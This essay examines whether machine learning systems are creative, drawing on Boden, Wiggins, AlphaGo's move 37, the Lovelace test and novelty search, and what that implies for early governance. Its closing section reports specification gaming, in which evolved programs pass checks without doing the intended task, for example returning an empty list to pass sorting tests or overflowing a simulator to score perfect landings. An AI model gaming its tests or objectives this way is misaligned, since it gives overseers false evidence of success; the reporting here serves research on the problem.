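# Whether machine learning systems can be creative, and what that would mean for governing them

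## The argument in outline, and the terms it uses

A computer program shows machine creativity, also called computational creativity, when it produces something that people would call creative if a person had made it, such as a melody, a chess move or a new molecule. People have doubted that machines can be creative since at least 1843, when Ada Lovelace wrote that the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer designed by Charles Babbage, could not originate anything. Learning systems, programs that improve at a task by working through data or by trial and error, now produce results that surprise the people who built them. Some writers think this is a reason to govern such systems sooner. The argument goes as follows.

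1. Learning systems find new and valuable things in spaces of possibilities that their makers have not surveyed.
2. Nobody can therefore list in advance what they will find.
3. Such systems increasingly run algorithmic regimes, lasting arrangements in which algorithms do much of the sorting, pricing, deciding or enforcing in some part of life.
4. Regimes are hard to change once people depend on them.

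Conclusion: governance should come early, before anyone knows the effects of these systems and before the regimes have hardened.

In premise 1, a space of possibilities is everything a system could produce under a given set of rules, whether or not anyone has looked at it. The argument combines premises from different writers, who have different worries and ask for different remedies.

### Where the premises come from

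C-Path is a program that learned to judge the outlook for breast cancer patients from images of their tumours. Pathologists suspected that the stroma, the supporting tissue around the cancer cells, might add something to a prognosis based on the cells. In a large study, C-Path found that the stroma was the better guide, contrary to prevailing medical opinion. Scherer (2016), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence Systems*, used the case to show why such programs would trouble the courts, where liability often depends on foreseeability, meaning whether a reasonable person could have expected the kind of harm that occurred. A program that searches more possibilities than a person can, without a person's rules of thumb, will sometimes return an answer its designers did not expect. This is much of what makes the program useful, so the designers intend it to behave in unforeseen ways, though they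 do not intend any particular unforeseen behaviour.

*Regulatory Markets* (2023) starts from a similar idea, that people value AI for solving problems they cannot solve themselves. It then adds a separate reason for premise 2, which is that the engineers who build a face recognition system or a language model cannot anticipate every way others will use it. This second reason has nothing to do with creativity, since people who sell kitchen knives cannot anticipate every use of them either.

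Schneier's (2021) essay on computer security, *Hackers Used to Be Humans. Soon, AIs Will Hack Humanity*, comes closest to making the whole argument. Schneier argued that learning systems consider more types of solution than people do and so will stumble on some that nobody anticipated, including ways around the intent of a rule. These systems already helped to decide who got parole, a bank loan, a college place or a job, and Schneier expected society to hand over more such decisions. He therefore ended by demanding that people work out now what role the technology should have. But he used the word "creative" only to describe human beings, and he mentioned entrenchment only once, in a remark that a legislative loophole might become so established that it would be politically impossible to close.

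Computer scientists have applied a shorter version of the argument to open-ended systems, which keep producing things that an observer finds new and can still learn from. In *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI*, Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020) asked whether anyone could control the creativity of such systems productively and predictably. In *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents*, Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2025) argued that novelty makes these systems unpredictable by nature, so safety work has to come before large-scale deployment. They reach this conclusion about timing directly from the first two premises, without mentioning regimes.

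Premise 3 belongs to the social sciences. *The Moral Economy of High-Tech Modernism* uses "algorithmic regimes" for decision-making systems that rely heavily on computation. In *Knowing in Algorithmic Regimes*, Jarke, Prietl and colleagues use the phrase to draw attention to whose knowledge counts as valid in these systems.

Premise 4 has the least support among these writers. Amoore, in *Machine learning political orders*, argues that when algorithmic systems reduce politics to the output of a model, they shut out other political claims and projects. This claim is about which political alternatives people can still imagine. Someone could accept it and still believe that a benefits agency could replace its software within a year. Premise 4 requires the stronger claim that the agency could not.

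The remedies differ too. Sheth and colleagues want safety research, audits and tested safeguards before deployment. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025), whose argument rests on the unpredictability of AI capabilities and does not need the word "creative", recommends giving policymakers the capacity and resources to act early and at scale, and to keep adjusting. Schneier puts most weight on institutions that can respond quickly once a loophole is found. A government with a limited budget would spend it differently under each approach, though all three could loosely be called "early governance".

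### How a learning system works

AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, contains most of the mechanisms the argument refers to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Creativity* (2023) describes how the program works.

A model is a mathematical function that turns an input into an output using many adjustable numbers, called weights. AlphaGo has two models: a policy network, which takes a board position and gives each possible move a probability, and a value network, which takes a position and estimates the chance of winning from there.

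Training means adjusting those weights until the outputs improve. The policy network first trained on 28.4 million moves from 160,000 games between strong human players. A learning algorithm gradually changed the weights so that the network gave a higher probability to the move the human had chosen in each position.

The objective is the score that training or search tries to raise, and it is the measure of whether a system has improved. The policy network's objective was at first agreement with the human move, and later it was winning. Neither score contains any theory of Go. The second doesn't penalize a winning move, even if every master would think it ugly.

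Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error, in which actions that earn reward become more likely. AlphaGo played millions of games against earlier versions of itself, and the training made the moves from games it won more likely. At this stage the program no longer copies human moves, so its play can drift away from human practice.

Search is any procedure that generates candidates, scores them and uses the scores to choose what to try next. During a match, AlphaGo built a tree of possible continuations and played some of them out to the end of the game. It combined the results with the value network's estimates and searched further along the branches that scored well. One setting also made it try moves the policy network did not recommend. The philosopher Marta Halina, whom the encyclopedia quotes, credits that setting with taking AlphaGo beyond its training.

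A language model does with text roughly what the policy network does with a board. It assigns a probability to every possible next word, or piece of a word, based on the words so far. A program picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Developers first train the model on a very large body of writing, much as AlphaGo began with human games. They then usually apply reinforcement learning, rewarding answers that people prefer or that a computer verifies as correct.

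AlphaGo also shows a gap between premises 1 and 2. Its makers could not have listed the moves it would choose, but they knew that each would be a legal move in Go. Scherer conceded that chess programs, too, had so far produced surprises only within chess. Premise 2 can therefore be read in two ways. On the mild reading, nobody can name in advance the particular items a system will find, but a regulator can still write rules for the kinds of item. On the strong reading, nobody can name even the kinds, so the regulator has nothing definite to write about. A board game gives no evidence for the strong reading.

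How closely a real institution resembles a board game depends partly on how much of it people have written down. Schneier noted that before a program can look for a loophole, somebody has to put the rules, the objective and some form of feedback into terms a computer can use. Chess meets all these requirements, and tax codes and financial markets come close. Most other human arrangements were vague enough in 2021 to have some protection from such programs. Language models can process a statute or a contract as written, so they have presumably reduced that protection.

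### What "creative" means

Researchers who study creativity in computers often start from the philosopher and cognitive scientist Margaret Boden's definition of creativity as the ability to produce ideas or objects that are "new, surprising, and valuable" (Boden, 2004, *Creativity in a Nutshell*). What psychologists call the standard definition requires only novelty and value. Each of Boden's three conditions involves an unstated choice that matters for the argument.

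Value is the most disputed term. A string of random letters is new but nobody calls it creative, so something beyond novelty seems necessary. Yet people also call harmful things creative. They speak of creative accounting, and philosophers have discussed inventive methods of torture at length. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes to Berys Gaut the view that a creative thing must be good of its kind, whether or not it is good. Premise 1 depends on this sense of value. A scheme that empties the public treasury can be an excellent tax scheme, and a system whose objective is after-tax profit would score it highly. If "valuable" meant "beneficial", premise 1 would cover only the discoveries that give governments the least to worry about.

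Boden distinguishes several kinds of surprise. A thing may be improbable, like an outsider winning the Derby. It may belong to a familiar style in which nobody had noticed it. This kind of surprise is the mark of exploration, which means finding new and valuable items while the rules stay fixed. Or it may have seemed impossible until someone changed the rules, which is transformation.

Something is psychologically novel if it is new to whoever produces it, and historically novel if no one has produced it before. Newton's calculus was psychologically novel even if Leibniz had developed it first. Boden's example is a twelve-year-old who has never read *Macbeth* and compares sleep to someone knitting up a ravelled sleeve. Anything historically novel must also be new to its producer, so psychological novelty is the more basic notion, and a theory of how creativity works has to explain it. Computers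 have produced both kinds: in *Computer Models of Creativity*, Boden (2009) mentions programs that drew scientific generalisations known for centuries, and a program from the early 1980s that designed a three-dimensional silicon chip and earned a patent, which requires that an invention not be obvious to a person skilled in the field.

Premise 2, however, depends on what is new to the people who have to make and enforce the rules, and neither term captures this. Suppose a language model recommends to ten thousand firms a tax loophole that a handful of accountants have used for years. The loophole is historically old, and it may be old to the model as well, if the training text described it, but a tax authority that had never heard of it is still unprepared. Now suppose a program proves a theorem that every specialist already believed. The proof is historically new but may upset nobody's plans.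 Creativity is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for the kind of novelty that matters to governance.

### Three strengths of the claim

"Machine learning systems are creative" can mean that some of their outputs are creative, that the systems themselves are, or that computation as such is. These claims need very different evidence, and they support different parts of the argument.

The claim about outputs is the easiest to establish, because it requires checking only whether a move, a picture or a proof is new, surprising and good of its kind, regardless of how it came about. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the corresponding property of a program, behaving as if it were creative, "weak artificial creativity". It says a number of programs have arguably had this property for some time, including AARON, Harold Cohen's drawing program, whose work has hung in the Tate. The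 claim about outputs is all that premise 1 requires. It supports premise 2 only in part, because premise 2 concerns what a system will do next, and a single brilliant output might be a fluke.

Expecting further surprises requires a claim about the system, and calling it "creative" can make that claim in a thin or a thick sense. Several philosophers treat creativity in people as a disposition, meaning an ability together with a tendency to use it. In the thin sense, a creative system has a standing tendency to produce new and valuable things, which anyone can test by running it again. Premise 2 requires creativity in this sense. In the thick sense, a creative system makes things by the right sort of process, though philosophers disagree about which process that is. The condition with the most explicit supporters is agency, though the encyclopedia counts only a handful of them. Agency means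 acting on goals, with some control over how one pursues them, and in a way that deserves credit or blame. According to the encyclopedia, recent systems plausibly meet the other conditions philosophers have proposed, and agency is perhaps the last one they have yet to meet.

Many people infer the thick claim from the outputs without noticing. *What is Creativity?* (2023) objects that if creative products were enough to make their producer creative, the world would have had creative computers for decades, which it counts against the reasoning. According to Chutaux (2026), in *Creativity in AI as Emergence from Domain-Limited Generative Models*, most research still infers creativity from finished outputs without examining the process that generated them. Scherer did not make this inference. He called the creativity of chess programs and C-Path "something of an illusion", a product of computing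 power and freedom from human bias, and held that only the unexpectedness of their actions should matter in law. If he is right, the thick claim supports none of the four premises. It would still matter to the question, raised by premise 3, of who answers for what a regime does, because a system that deserved blame might reduce the blame on the people who built and installed it.

Some philosophers of computation defend the strongest claim, that computation is creative by its nature. This would establish premise 1 for learning systems, but also for everything else that runs on a computer. A payroll program from 1975 would count as creative, so the claim would give no reason to treat learning systems differently from software that governments have dealt with for half a century. No version of the claim supports premise 4, because how hard a regime is to change depends on contracts, habits, budgets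 and law, and even an uncreative payroll program can be very hard to replace.

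## Exploring a space of possibilities and changing it

AlphaGo could not change the rules of Go, so its makers could count on it to play legal moves. The makers of a system that can change its own rules may not have that guarantee. Boden based her account of creativity on this difference between exploring a space of possibilities and transforming it, and the computer scientist Geraint Wiggins later formalized her account.

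### Combining, exploring and transforming

Boden distinguishes three kinds of creativity, one for each kind of surprise. Combinational creativity puts familiar ideas together in an unfamiliar way, as William Harvey did when he described the heart as a pump. Any program can pair stored ideas at random, but few of the pairs will have a link that people find worth noticing. JAPE, a program from the 1990s, made riddles such as "What do you call a depressed train? A low-comotive". It needed templates for nine types of joke and a network of more than 30,000 entries recording meaning, sound, spelling, syllables and grammar. In 2009 Boden judged combination the easiest of the three kinds for people and the hardest for computers, because no program had anything like an adult's store of knowledge. Language models have since removed much of that obstacle.

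Exploratory creativity takes place inside a conceptual space, Boden's term for a structured style of thinking that some group already shares, such as a school of painting or a theory in chemistry. Mostly unstated rules determine what fits the style. Some spaces are tiny. People have made every possible move in noughts and crosses countless times, but not every possible move in chess. Boden compares exploration to driving with a road map. A driver who turns off the motorway may find a village that is new to them but already on the map.

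Transformational creativity changes the space of possibilities itself. If all organic molecules must be strings of carbon atoms, a ring-shaped one is impossible, and searching among strings will never find one. Friedrich von Kekulé changed that rule by proposing that benzene is a ring, which opened up aromatic chemistry for chemists to explore for many years. Boden thinks transformation can be the most surprising of the three kinds of creativity, but that it is rare. Even Mozart, Crick and Watson spent most of their time exploring existing spaces.

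The border between exploring a space and changing it is hard to draw, because any change of rule, however trivial, allows something that was not allowed before. An amateur painter who slightly alters the style they learned has, strictly speaking, transformed it. Boden would count small tweaks as exploration and leave people to judge which changes are fundamental. Two programs for evolving pictures show how much the size of the change matters. Both make random changes to the code that generates an image, and a person picks the results to breed from. Karl Sims's program could nest one image-generating program inside another, so a picture might look nothing like its parent, and the program could not keep to any one style for long enough to explore it. The sculptor William Latham allowed only minor changes, such as a new value for a number, and got pictures that he could not have imagined but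 that still looked like his own work.

### Wiggins's formal version

Wiggins (2006), in *A preliminary framework for description, analysis and comparison of creative systems*, tried to make Boden's distinction exact. The main parts of his framework are these:

- **U**, the universe, contains every possible item, finished or unfinished, including an empty one from which a search can start.
- **R** is the set of rules that say what counts as an item of the relevant kind. Applying R to U gives the conceptual space, **C**.
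- **T** is the set of rules for traversal, the method by which a particular creator gets from some items to others.
- **E** is the set of rules for evaluation, which pick out the items worth having.

Boden had not separated R from T. Once they are separate, an item can belong to C and still be out of a creator's reach, because no series of steps under T leads to it. Wiggins compares an expert organist, who can harmonise a chorale in the style of Bach at first sight, with a student struggling to do it for the first time. Both work under the same R, but their techniques differ, so each has a different T.

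A creator might therefore transform either R or T. Wiggins supposes that people working in a field largely agree on R, so a valued change to it is a paradigm shift, though sometimes a small one. A change to T affects only what one creator can reach. He also describes ways the parts can fail to fit together. In "generative uninspiration", the space contains valuable items but the creator's method never reaches one. In "aberration", the method produces something that R does not allow, and the audience has to decide whether to reject it or revise R.

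### Four-note tunes

If a tune has four notes and each note is one of seven pitches, there are 7 × 7 × 7 × 7 = 2,401 possible tunes. Adding to R the rule that the first and last notes must match leaves 7 × 7 × 7 = 343 tunes in the space, because the first note then determines the last.

Let T be a method that starts from one of these tunes and changes one inner note at a time. At each step it has 12 options, six other pitches for each of the two inner notes. T can get to any tune with the same outer notes in at most two steps, so it can reach 7 × 7 = 49 tunes, counting the one it started from. It can never reach the other 294, which also obey the rules, because their outer notes are different. The space is therefore divided into seven groups of 49 tunes, one for each outer pitch.

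If E is a preference for smooth tunes, in which each note repeats the previous one or moves to a neighbouring pitch, 43 of the 343 tunes pass. A search that starts with the middle pitch at both ends can find seven of them, and one that starts with the lowest pitch there can find only four.

A composer who wanted to reach the rest of the tunes could change T so that it can also move both outer notes together. Every one of the 343 tunes would then be at most three steps away, and R would stay the same. The composer could also change the outer notes one at a time, passing through a tune that breaks the rule. This is aberration, used here to get from one group of valid tunes to another that T could not otherwise reach.

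Changing R has quite different effects. The table shows how many tunes each set of rules allows and how many the original method can reach starting from a tune whose outer notes match.

| Rules | Tunes allowed | Tunes the original method can reach |
|---|---|---|
| Seven pitches, outer notes match | 343 | 49 |
| Eight pitches, outer notes match | 512 | 64 |
| Seven pitches, outer notes free | 2,401 | 49 |
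| Eight pitches, outer notes free | 4,096 | 64 |

An eighth pitch adds 169 tunes, and the original method can reach 15 of them. Dropping the matching rule adds 2,058 tunes, about twelve times as many, but the method can reach none of them because it never changes the first and last notes. Changing the rules can therefore allow many new tunes in principle without affecting what the system produces, and changing the method can produce many new tunes under the old rules. Wiggins remarks that an outsider often could not tell which of the two had changed.

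He also questions Boden's view that transformation is generally the more significant kind. A new rule might allow just one extra item, and a dull one, while exploration might find something that every other creator's method had missed.

### Transformation one level up

A program can search among sets of rules as well as among tunes. It could try each of the four sets in the table, check which good tunes that set allows, and keep the best set. Such a program changes the rules for tunes, but it does so by exploring a space of four options that is itself defined by a fixed rule. In every option, there are either seven or eight pitches, and the matching rule is either on or off.

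Wiggins shows that the same approach works in general. R and T are expressions in a language, so a program can search that language, using a further set of rules for which expressions are well formed, how to get from one to another, and which are good. At a minimum, a change of rules is good if it lets in a new item that is valuable under the original E. Transformational creativity is then exploratory creativity at the meta-level, as the AI researcher Alan Bundy had suggested informally.

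Bundy gives his own example, rugby, in a comment on Boden's essay *Can computer models help us to understand human creativity?* (National Humanities Center, 2010). Teams explore the game by finding new tactics within its rules. The International Rugby Board transforms the game when it changes the rules, perhaps to speed up play or make scrums safer. But the board is also exploring a space of possible rulebooks, guided by the constant aims of keeping the game safe and appealing to spectators.

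Boden and Wiggins both still distinguished exploration from transformation, but for different reasons. Boden held that exploration keeps all the starting rules, while transformation changes some of them, whether or not a higher rule governs the change. Wiggins argued that to search among sets of rules, a creator must be in some sense aware of the rules it is applying, and that one who breaks them by accident has only been lucky. On a modest reading of "aware", a program would qualify if it could represent and rewrite its own rules.

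Boden's reply preserves the distinction between exploration and transformation, but only relative to a choice of rules. A language model writes by picking pieces of text from a fixed list, so everything it writes is exploration under that rule. If it proposed something as radical as Kekulé's ring, the proposal would still be exploration in that sense, but it would be a transformation relative to the chemistry of the day. Calling a system "transformational" is therefore not very informative without specifying which rules it changed.

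A regulator can make different predictions at each level. If the tune program keeps to the rules in the first row of the table, the first and last notes of every tune will match. If it can switch between rows, that prediction fails, but every tune will still have four notes drawn from at most eight pitches. So showing that a system changes its rules does not establish the strong reading of premise 2, that nobody can name even the kinds of thing it will find. The limits on those changes must also be unknown, or as uninformative as "the output will be text".

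### How AlphaGo came to play move 37

In the second game against Lee Sedol in March 2016, AlphaGo's 37th move turned away from a group of its stones on the lower half of the board and placed a stone just beneath a single white one elsewhere. Snell (2016), in *The sadness and beauty of a computer that plays Go*, quotes Cade Metz's report in *Wired* that the commentators could not begin to evaluate the move. The European champion, Fan Hui, said it was not a human move. From its own data, Google estimated the chance of a human playing it at 1 in 10,000. Lee had thought of AlphaGo as a machine for calculating probabilities until he saw the move. Google DeepMind's page about the match, *AlphaGo*, quotes him as saying, "Surely, AlphaGo is creative."

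*Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes the version of the program that beat Fan Hui five months before the match with Lee. The version that played Lee used a similar approach. A policy network trained on human games predicted experts' moves 57 per cent of the time in positions it had not seen. A second version of the network, trained further through self-play, won more than 80 per cent of its games against the first. Yet the program's search worked better when it used suggestions from the first, weaker network. Silver and colleagues presume that this is because people consider a varied set of promising moves, while reinforcement learning concentrates on the single best one.

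The search therefore started from human expectations and needed some way to overrule them. At each position in the tree, it followed the move with the highest score on a formula that in simplified form reads:

score = Q + c × P / (1 + N)

Q is the average result of the simulations that have passed through the move. P is the probability the policy network gives it, N is the number of times the search has tried it, and c sets the weight of the second term, which is a bonus for moves that look promising but that the search has seldom tried. Suppose one move has a P of one half and another a P of 1 in 10,000. If their average results were equal, the search would favour the likely move until it had tried it about 5,000 times, when the bonuses would be equal. If the unlikely move then led to good positions, its Q would rise and the search would return to it more and more often. At the end, the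 program played the move it had tried most.

Q, the search's estimate of a move's value, combined the value network's estimates with the results of quick playouts under a simpler policy, and AlphaGo was strongest when both had equal weight. The value network had trained on 30 million positions, each from a different game the program had played against itself, so it could give a high score to a position that human players would not have aimed for. Silver and colleagues explain how the search can select a move like move 37, but they published before the match with Lee and so don't give the figures for that move.

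In Wiggins's terms, R here is the rules of Go. AlphaGo's policy network and search tree covered only legal moves, so it could not leave the space. Move 37 had been available for the more than 2,500 years that people have played Go. They had overlooked it because of their T, the habits strong players use to choose which moves to consider. AlphaGo found it by exploring the same space with a different T.

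Move 37 broke the conventions of expert players, but that need not mean it transformed the game, because a player who ignores those conventions is still playing Go. Bozenhard's philosophy thesis, *Criss-Crossing Creativity*, observes that writers often explain creativity as rule-breaking but disagree about what it is to break a rule. If the conventions are the relevant rules, the move could count as a small transformation of them. But AlphaGo never had these conventions as rules. They entered the program only as probabilities, which the search could outweigh.

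The 1 in 10,000 figure measures only how unexpected the move was, and most moves that experts almost never play are presumably bad. Humans also find moves that are both unexpected and good. Google gave the same figure for Lee's move 78 in the fourth game, the only game he won.

### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

AlphaZero, a later DeepMind program, learned chess by playing against itself, with no human supervision. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) developed a method for extracting chess concepts from AlphaZero that seemed to go beyond what human players knew. They then tested whether four top grandmasters could learn these concepts by studying prototype positions for each one, and all four got better at solving such positions. Schut and colleagues concluded that AlphaZero may encode knowledge that people do not yet have but can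 grasp.

Four players is a very small group, and getting better at selected positions does not necessarily mean winning more games. Still, the result fits the account of move 37. The grandmasters already knew the rules of chess, so any lasting gain must have been in their T, the way they look for moves. The result also suggests that experts may be able to understand a discovery afterwards even if nobody could have named it in advance, at least in a game where they can check the answer.

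### The objection that people defined the space

People wrote the rules of Go, made winning the objective and built the search, so one might say that AlphaGo only looked where people had told it to look, and that the creativity was theirs. A reader of the 2010 essay raised a weak version of this objection, that such programs just try everything, and Boden replied that this is feasible only in very small spaces. Go has about 250 legal moves in a typical position and games last about 150 moves, so a program cannot search every possible game. Silver and colleagues report that AlphaGo evaluated thousands of times fewer positions against Fan Hui than the chess computer Deep Blue did against Garry Kasparov.

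Critics made a better version of the objection about BACON, a family of programs that from the 1970s on rediscovered Ohm's law, Kepler's third law and other results from experimental data. Programmers had primed them to look for mathematical relationships, starting with the simplest. The critics said that the great achievement of Galileo and his successors was to ask whether nature follows mathematical patterns at all. Boden accepted that the programs only explored a space that the scientists had transformed. But she held that exploration is creative too, and that human scientists spend nearly all their time on it. People also get their conceptual spaces from their culture and seldom invent one. A standard that denied creativity to AlphaGo because it did not invent Go would also deny it to Lee Sedol.

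Boden argued that a program determines what a computer can do, but that the program's author cannot say what that will be. She was replying to the claim that a computer can do only what its program tells it to do. If programmers could predict the results, there would be no bugs. Harold Cohen rated his drawing program AARON above himself as a colourist, calling himself first-class and AARON world-class.

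Bundy applied the objection to transformation. When a program changes its own rules, a human programmer has nearly always built the space of possible changes, and he thought building it was the hard part. Boden agreed that this is the normal case, but suggested that genetic algorithms, which vary and select programs over many generations, might be an exception because the space itself evolves. The picture programs support this only weakly, since Sims and Latham had each decided what sorts of change to allow. Her stronger example was a University of Sussex team that was evolving oscillator circuits in hardware and ended up with a primitive radio receiver, which picked up a signal from a nearby computer monitor. The team had not foreseen the physical effects that made this possible.

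In science, the objection concerns concepts. The philosopher Emanuele Ratti argued that machine learning in molecular biology can extend existing families of models but cannot change how biologists conceive of what they study, because biologists need their existing concepts to label the training data or interpret the results. Champion replies in *Strong Novelty Regained* that a label can identify a thing without explaining it. For example, a system that predicts where aftershocks will occur may train on places labelled "aftershock" or "no aftershock". Those labels don't specify how aftershocks are related to the main shock, which is the theoretically interesting question. A system could therefore stay within the space of possibilities its designers gave it and still find something that leads them to change their own concepts.

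## Search that finds what its designers did not intend

The view that a program's achievements belong to its authors goes back to Lovelace, who denied that the Analytical Engine could originate anything and wrote that it could do whatever people knew how to order it to perform. She pointed out in the same notes that people need not know the results beforehand, because the engine could evaluate a formula nobody had worked out as long as somebody knew the series of operations. She even considered making up mathematical laws arbitrarily and setting the engine to work on them, which might give results that nobody would otherwise have thought of obtaining. She expected little practical use from this and called it a kind of philosophical amusement.

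In 1950 Alan Turing replied to one version of the objection, that a machine can never take people by surprise. He said machines surprised him very often, largely because he had not calculated carefully enough what they would do. He thought the objection wrongly assumed that anyone who knows a fact immediately knows everything that follows from it. He had written a small program for the Manchester computer that took any sixteen-figure number and returned another within two seconds, and he defied anyone to learn enough from its results to predict the result for an untried number.

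Surprise of this kind depends on what the observer knows. Someone with the Manchester program's code and enough patience could have predicted every reply.

### The Lovelace test

In *Creativity, the Turing Test, and the (Better) Lovelace Test*, Bringsjord, Bello and Ferrucci (2001) wanted a stricter standard than surprise. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *The Turing Test*, they called Turing's reply "mysterious" at best and "incompetent" at worst. Computers do unintended things because people are not clever or careful enough, or because hardware occasionally fails, and in their view neither counts as originating something. The encyclopedia entry objects that people originate something in nearly every conversation, when they produce new sentences that suit the occasion. It left open whether a computer could do the same, and language models now do so routinely.

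Under the Lovelace test, a program passes if it meets three conditions:

- It produces some output.
- The output comes from a process that the program can repeat, and is not the result of a hardware error.
- The program's designer, or someone with the same knowledge and resources, cannot explain how the program produced it.

Riedl (2014), in *The Lovelace 2.0 Test of Artificial Creativity and Intelligence*, reports the criticism that no program can pass the original Lovelace Test, because anyone with the resources to build the program could also explain its output, given enough time. This criticism also covers learning systems, because the designer can work out what data a system would have needed to produce that output.

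Whether the critics are right depends on what counts as an explanation. An engineer can record every operation a program carries out, including any random numbers it draws, and replay the run. If such a record counts as an explanation, every program fails, and so would a person if someone recorded their brain in the same detail. If a person must be able to follow the explanation, many systems pass, at least for a while. The developers of a large language model can record all its arithmetic and still not know why it produced one phrase rather than another.

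*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) describes a harder case, a circuit evolved by Adrian Thompson. Thompson wanted a reconfigurable chip to tell a high-frequency signal from a lower-frequency one, and after 5,000 generations of evolution it did so perfectly. He then disabled the elements that were not connected to the main circuit, expecting no effect, but the chip's performance got worse. The circuit had been relying on subtle electromagnetic coupling with those elements. It also depended on manufacturing quirks of that particular chip and on the temperature of the lab. A complete log of the evolutionary run would not have revealed the coupling, because it would show only which designs scored well.

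With time and good instruments, somebody could presumably explain the coupling too, so the critics are right that no system is certain to keep passing the test. But then the test measures how much the designers understand so far, and a system could stop counting as creative because somebody published a good analysis of it.

Riedl proposed a replacement test that drops the demand for an inexplicable output. An evaluator asks for a type of work that meets certain constraints, such as a story in which aliens abduct a boy and the girl he loves saves the world with the help of a talking cat. The evaluator keeps adding constraints until the program fails, and the program's score is the average number of challenges it passes with different evaluators. No story generator could pass in 2014, but a current language model writes the talking-cat story without difficulty. The evaluator asks for a result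 without knowing any series of operations that would produce it, whereas Lovelace assumed people would have to supply the operations.

### How evolutionary search works

Programmers who use evolutionary search also specify a result and leave the operations open. The procedure imitates breeding:

1. The programmer decides how to write a candidate solution as data. For a walking robot, this might be a list of numbers that control its joints.
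2. The computer creates a first population of candidates, usually at random.
3. It tries each one out and scores it with a fitness function, which is this field's name for the objective. The robot's score might be the distance it walks before it falls.
4. It copies the candidates with the highest scores and discards most of the others.
5. It changes the copies slightly at random, and may also mix parts of two parents.
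6. It returns to step 3 with the new population, and goes on for hundreds or thousands of generations.

The programmer can measure a walk without knowing how to produce one. Turing had already compared training a machine to evolution. He likened the structure of a machine that learns like a child to hereditary material, changes in that structure to mutation, and the experimenter's judgment to natural selection. He hoped that an intelligent experimenter would be faster than nature, because someone who can trace the cause of a weakness can often think of a change to fix it.

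### Rewarding difference instead of progress

A score that measures progress can lead a search into a dead end. Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, give the example of a Chinese finger trap, a woven tube that tightens around your fingers when you pull. To get out, you first have to push your fingers further in, and a score that measured how close they were to being free would penalize this step.

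Their alternative, novelty search, ignores progress and rewards a candidate for behaving differently from earlier ones. The computer keeps an archive of behaviours that were unusual when they first appeared. It compares each new candidate with the archive and the current population, and finds the k behaviours most similar to it, where k is a number the programmer chooses. The candidate's score is its average distance from them:

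novelty = (d₁ + d₂ + … + dₖ) / k

Lehman and Stanley tested the method on simulated robots in a maze. They defined a robot's behaviour as the place where it stopped, and the distance between two behaviours as the square of the distance between those places. If k is 3, a robot that stops 1, 2 and 3 units from its nearest predecessors scores (1 + 4 + 9) / 3, or about 4.7. A robot that stops 10, 11 and 12 units from its own scores about 122, even if it is further from the exit.

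Each robot had six sensors that measured the distance to obstacles and four that detected the direction of the goal, and a small neural network turned the readings into movement. One search rewarded robots for finishing close to the goal, another rewarded novelty, and a third chose parents at random. Each search ran 40 times on each map. On the medium map, the goal search and novelty search both succeeded every time, but the goal search needed an average of 56,334 trials of individual robots, while novelty search needed 18,274. The results differed much more on the harder map, which had dead ends close to the goal.

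| Search | Runs that solved the hard map |
|---|---|
| Rewards closeness to the goal | 3 of 40 |
| Selects at random | 4 of 40 |
| Rewards novelty | 39 of 40 |

The goal search kept breeding robots that got stuck in dead ends, because any robot that started on the right route scored worse at first. Novelty search soon ran out of new places near the start for robots to stop, so a robot could then score well only by getting round more walls. All three searches covered the same space of possible robots, so this is another case of a different method reaching possibilities that were always there.

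Novelty search still has an objective, in the sense of a score to raise, and people still decide what counts as different. When Lehman and Stanley described each robot's behaviour only by its distance from the goal, so that robots in quite different places could count as the same, novelty search solved the hard map in 11 of 40 runs. Much of novelty's usefulness in the original maze also depended on the walls. When they removed two of the outer walls, robots could wander off into empty space and be novel there without learning anything about the maze. Novelty search then succeeded in only 5 of 100 runs and the goal search in 2, a difference that was not statistically significant.

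Other designers limit novelty through the score itself. *Real-time Learning and Evolution in Robotic Art Installations* (Audry and Kelly, 2026) describes *Vessels*, a 2015 art installation of 10 to 20 small robots on water. When two robots meet, they mix the strings of code that control their sounds, lights and movements. The score rewards new behaviour but penalizes changes to a robot's original code, so the robots keep varying but still resemble one another.

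### What researchers asked for and what evolved

Lehman and colleagues collected 32 stories of evolutionary searches that surprised the people running them. They chose these from 90 submissions as a "greatest hits", so the collection doesn't show how often such surprises happen. It does contain first-hand accounts of what people wanted, measured and got.

A researcher named Krcah wanted simulated creatures that could jump. He first scored them on the greatest height their centre of gravity reached. Most runs produced creatures about 15 cm tall that jumped about 7 cm, but some produced tall towers that scored well by standing still. He then changed the score to the height reached by the block that started lowest. Some creatures now did almost ten times better, and when he watched them he saw a heavy head on a long thin pole. The creature kicked off and fell head first, which swung its foot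 high into the air without a jump.

GenProg repairs faulty software by evolving changes to the code. MIT Lincoln Labs tried it on a program that sometimes failed to put numbers in order. The score was the number of tests passed, and the tests checked whether the numbers in the output were in order. GenProg produced a program that always returned an empty list, which passed because an empty list contains no numbers that are out of order.

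In 1997 Robert Feldt wanted software to control the brakes that stop an aircraft when it lands on a carrier. He tested each candidate program in a simulator, with higher scores for less stress on the aircraft, the cable and the pilot. Candidates with near-perfect scores appeared almost at once, even for heavy bombers. They applied a force so large that the computer could not store the number, which rolled over to zero, and the simulator recorded a perfectly gentle landing.

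A team wanted a six-legged robot to have a wide range of gaits to fall back on if it was damaged. They searched for the fastest gait for every combination of the share of time each foot spent on the ground. They assumed that the robot could not walk without any of its feet touching the ground, but the search found a gait in which a simulated robot flipped onto its back and walked on its elbows.

### Loopholes, bugs and inventions

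GenProg's empty list is an example of specification gaming, which means meeting the objective as written without achieving what its author wanted. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) compares it to King Midas, who asked that everything he touched turn to gold and then could not eat, and to a student who copies homework to get a good mark. The falling pole is another example. The fault lay in the score rather than the simulation, since a real pole with a heavy head would fall in much the same way.

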